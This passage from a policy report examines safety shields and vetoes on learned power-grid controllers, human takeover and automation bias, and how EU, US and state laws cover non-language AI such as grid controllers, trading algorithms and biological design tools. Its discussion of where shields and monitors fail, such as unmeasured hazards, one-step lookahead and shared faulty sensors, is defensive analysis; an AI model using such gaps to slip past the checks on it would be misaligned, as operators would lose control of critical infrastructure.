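The shield roughly tripled the plain policy's survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits. A shield can reject a harmful command but cannot undo a fault that has already happened. If losing one line overloads another, doing nothing leaves the overload in place.

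The shielded hierarchy survived every run, though the shield intervened only once in every four runs, so most of the improvement over the shielded plain policy probably came from the hierarchy's better choice of actions. Malik did not report results for a hierarchy without a shield in this test, so the effects of the hierarchy and the shield are hard to separate.

A shield only blocks bad commands, so it still needs a competent controller to choose good ones. With no disconnected lines, a random policy with a shield lasted 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for a learned policy without a shield and 188 for the same kind of learned policy with one.

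Malik concludes that plain learned policies are brittle and that the combination of hierarchy and shield is what works. The results on a larger grid with 118 substations support this less clearly. All the methods, including the plain policy, survived all 200 steps there, although Malik had trained them only on the small grid. The plain policy's peak load was 0.88, close to the shielded hierarchy's 0.87. Peak load was 0.91 with the shield alone, which made 18.8 vetoes per run, and 0.98 with the hierarchy alone.

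The small number of runs and their short length also limit what the stress test can show. Twenty runs without a collapse show only that the failure rate in such tests is probably below 14% (by the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few trials). At five minutes per step, each run covered less than 17 hours of operation.

A shield protects only against hazards that someone has specified and that its sensors can measure. Malik's shield checks line loads, so it would not have detected the rising voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. Engineers could now add a voltage limit, but the shield would still miss the first event of a new kind. Pre-trade limits on orders have the same weakness, as does synthesis screening when a hazardous design resembles nothing on the list.

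Malik's shield checks one step ahead, and Malik acknowledges that it would have to check further ahead to catch overloads that spread after a delay. In a real grid, it would also need a fast and accurate model to replace the simulator. If the shield and the controller rely on the same faulty sensor, both may be wrong at once.

The record of vetoes is useful even when the shield works. In the stress test, the shield rejected about one in seven of the plain policy's commands, from which an operator would have learned that the policy was unsuited to the conditions well before the grid collapsed. A sudden rise in vetoes could warn operators that conditions have moved away from the training data, and they don't need to understand the network to use it.

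### Human override

When the automatic protections fail, a person may still be able to take control, but they have to notice the problem, understand it and act before the damage is done. In a 2017 driving-simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers were asked to take over from an automated car in non-emergency conditions. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and some took more than 20 seconds.

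In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver, whose job was to intervene, was looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. US investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's failure to guard against complacency in people who supervise automation.

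Even attentive people can defer too much to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists could see the images and could have ignored the suggestions. A grid operator who sees only a summary of the controller's readings would have less evidence for disagreeing.

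CISA's warning that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills has some support from medicine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the decline.

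Operators who have lost or never learned a skill are especially dangerous when automation hands them control because conditions have become difficult. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had never been trained to fly manually at high altitude in those conditions. No AI was involved, but the death toll was more than four times the legal threshold for a catastrophe.

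A learned controller that returns control to people whenever its readings look unfamiliar would put dispatchers in a similar position. They would take over the grid when it is least stable, having had little recent practice at running it. Handing over earlier would help, because they would still have time to study the situation.

Practice can preserve some skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Grid companies could similarly schedule shifts in which dispatchers work without the learned controller, though they would lose its benefits during those hours. The companies would also learn, before an emergency, whether their staff could still run the grid without it.

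## Which of these systems the law covers

Shields, long tests and regular manual practice cost money, so whether companies adopt them depends partly on what the law requires. Some laws apply to AI models that are large and versatile, whatever people use them for, and these laws mostly don't cover systems without language. Other laws apply to systems that do particular jobs, including trading algorithms and some grid controllers. Most biological design tools fall under neither kind of law.

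### The European test for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily tell from this whether their own model counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, therefore set an indicative test with two parts:

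- The model's training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with a billion parameters would pass the threshold of 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs, which by the same rule took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the threshold.

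Evo 2 still fails the test because it generates DNA. Paragraph 19 of the guidelines explains that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." Nobody can use Evo 2's DNA to work through a legal problem or plan a journey. This reasoning excludes DNA even though someone could argue that a string of the letters A, C, G and T is text, especially since the Commission counts computer code as text. Image and video generators count because they can produce so many kinds of picture, although the Commission accepts that they are usually narrower than language models.

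Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained only to play chess or video games falls outside the definition even if its training used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. So does a model trained with the same number of operations only to simulate weather patterns or physical systems. A learned grid controller would also fall outside because, like these models, it generates no language and does one job.

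Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even though it produces text and however much computation its training took. A model that fails the test still counts if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and performs a wide range of tasks well. It is unclear whether this could include Evo 2, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes as general-purpose. Halstead, writing for GovAI before the guidelines appeared, thought the Act's definition could not plausibly apply to biological tools, because even the versatile ones do far fewer kinds of task than a chatbot. The Commission's examples include no biological model. The exception would be more likely to cover the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build, if those agents learned many unrelated jobs without producing text or speech.

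Even if Evo 2 counted as a general-purpose model, its developers would have few duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, between four and five times Evo 2's total. The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose.

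The test had not changed by 30 July 2026, when the law firm Mayer Brown's update *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave the same threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

### Breadth and danger

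The main argument for the test is that it is easy to apply. A developer knows what a model produces and can estimate the computation without much difficulty, whereas the European Commission considers a full list of qualifying abilities infeasible. Breadth also matters for the purpose of these rules, because other companies build general-purpose models into many products and need to know what the models can and can't do, a need that doesn't arise with a chess program.

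The objection is that breadth is a poor measure of danger. The test would cover a mediocre chatbot trained with enough computation but not a protein model that did one hazardous thing well. The Commission itself calls computation an imperfect proxy for generality and capability.

According to the guidelines, the Commission first proposed a lower threshold, then raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. That reasoning may be sensible for language models, but universities produce most of the published biological models.

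The objection applies more to the Act than to the guidelines, which interpret the Act's definition, and that definition is about generality. Extending it to protein models would mostly produce paperwork about copyright and training data. A rule aimed at hazardous biological abilities would do more, but GovAI points out that the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention them. The Commission can propose a new area of risk once a year, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to agree.

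### Exemptions for research and defence

The Act doesn't apply to AI that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. Halstead thinks this exemption could plausibly cover biological tools. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so even a hazardous model can qualify. A university that let anyone download such a model might find it harder to argue that research was the sole purpose, especially if drug companies used it commercially.

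Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that companies never release. The European Commission treats a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. A drug company with a sufficiently general private model might therefore have duties under the Act, though one with a narrow protein model would have none under this chapter.

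The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This leaves out missile-warning models, which are one of the few routes to a global catastrophe from these systems.

### Safety components in infrastructure

The Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, so they can apply to systems with no language ability. They cover safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers will have to manage risks, check their training data, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. An AI grid controller could meet these requirements without producing explanations in words.

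The rules for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Rules for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

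The rules do not apply to systems already in use on 2 December 2027 unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installed a learned controller in November 2027 could run it for years without having to comply. The company would probably have to retrain the controller as the grid changed, and lawyers could disagree about whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

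The 2026 regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely to improve performance or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception is important for learned controllers because a developer could describe a controller that reduces energy losses as an optimiser, even though a wrong command from it might cut power to a hospital.

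The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, begin to explain which systems count as high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, an infrastructure system must meet three conditions. It must be a safety component, serve one of the listed sectors, and be operated by an organisation that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same system would fall outside the rules at a company without that designation.

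The draft's examples, which the European Commission also lists online, show how fine the distinctions are.

| What the AI system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | High-risk |
| Predicts sewage overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | High-risk |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage, as one of several safeguards | Not high-risk |
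| Forecasts electricity demand, with core safety functions handled separately | Not high-risk |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision | Not high-risk |

The imbalance forecaster is the most doubtful of these cases. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead the operator and electricity traders, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt supply, but it leaves the system out because the link to harm is indirect. Harm from a forecast is nearly always indirect, though, because it comes through the people who rely on the forecast. The draft also predates the final text of the regulation, which covers systems whose failure "would endanger health and safety" and doesn't require a direct link, so the final guidelines may have to address this.

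American grid operators have had binding reliability standards since 2007, under a law that Congress passed after the 2003 blackout. These standards apply whatever software an operator uses. CISA and its partners have published guidance on AI in operational technology, but it is only advice.

### Trading rules

Trading algorithms are subject to the most developed rules of any system in this group, and most of those rules are older than current AI law. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. This definition covers programs that learned their strategy by Q-learning as well as those with fixed rules.

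Firms that use trading programs must tell their regulator, test the programs before use and set limits on the programs' orders. They must also have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. In the United States, the SEC's 2010 rule on pre-trade controls also applies to orders from any kind of program. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not trading.

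These rules would limit a failure like Knight Capital's. But they mainly require each firm to control its own programs, so they do much less to limit harm that arises between firms, such as a run on a fund or the learned collusion that is hard to address under existing law.

### The American threshold for biological models

For about 15 months, the United States had a rule specifically for large biological models. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers had to describe their training plans, their security measures and the results of any safety tests.

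The order set a lower threshold for biological models because they could be worrying at a much smaller size than a chatbot. But the threshold still used computation to identify risk, and it applied to very few models. GovAI found three publicly known models above 10²³ operations: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Galactica's training data was mostly scientific text, so it probably wasn't trained "primarily" on biological sequences. The order also didn't require developers to assess their tools' dangers or to withhold hazardous ones.

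Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Evo 2 appeared the following month, trained with about 22 times the computation above which the order would have required a report. The DNA screening bill, S.3741, would place no requirements on the developers of design tools.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier models", a term it defines without mentioning language. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one that was trained on a broad data set, is designed for generality of output and can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

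A versatile model of DNA might meet the first condition, but Evo 2 used only about one forty-fifth of the computation that the second requires. Grid controllers, trading programs and weather models meet neither condition, because they are too narrow and too small. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would exclude almost any university.

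The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows its reach further. A disaster must pass the law's threshold for size, and the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A biological design tool could give such weapons help without using language. But regardless of how many people died, a power grid controller that blacked out a region through an ordinary mistake would probably not meet the definition.

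New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to covering systems without language. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It did not require the model to be general, so it would have covered a narrow biological model of that size. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions, including the requirement for a foundation model.

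Both laws could still apply when a language agent operates a design tool, because the agent's language model may be a frontier model. That model's developer would have to consider how the agent might help someone create a weapon, while the design tool's developer would have no duties under either law. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to SB 53's definitions every year, so the state could reconsider the threshold for biological models each time.

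| System | EU AI Act | Other rules | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tool | Usually none; general-purpose duties if exceptionally broad and not solely for research | US reporting duty revoked in 2025; DNA screening applies to some orders | Only a broad model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Weather model | Usually none; high-risk if it serves as a safety component of listed infrastructure | None aimed at the model itself | No |
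| Missile-warning model | Excluded if exclusively military | National commitments to human control of nuclear decisions | No, at present sizes |
| Grid controller | High-risk from 2 December 2027, if a safety component at a designated operator | Binding US reliability standards for the operator; CISA's voluntary guidance | No |
| Trading algorithm | Not on the high-risk list | MiFID II; SEC pre-trade controls; circuit breakers | No |
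| General agent that learns without language | General-purpose duties through the exception in paragraph 20 | Depends on the agent's job | Yes, if a broad model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Language agent running a design tool | Covers the language model, but usually not the tool | DNA screening applies to some orders | Cover a language model above 10²⁶ operations, but not the tool |
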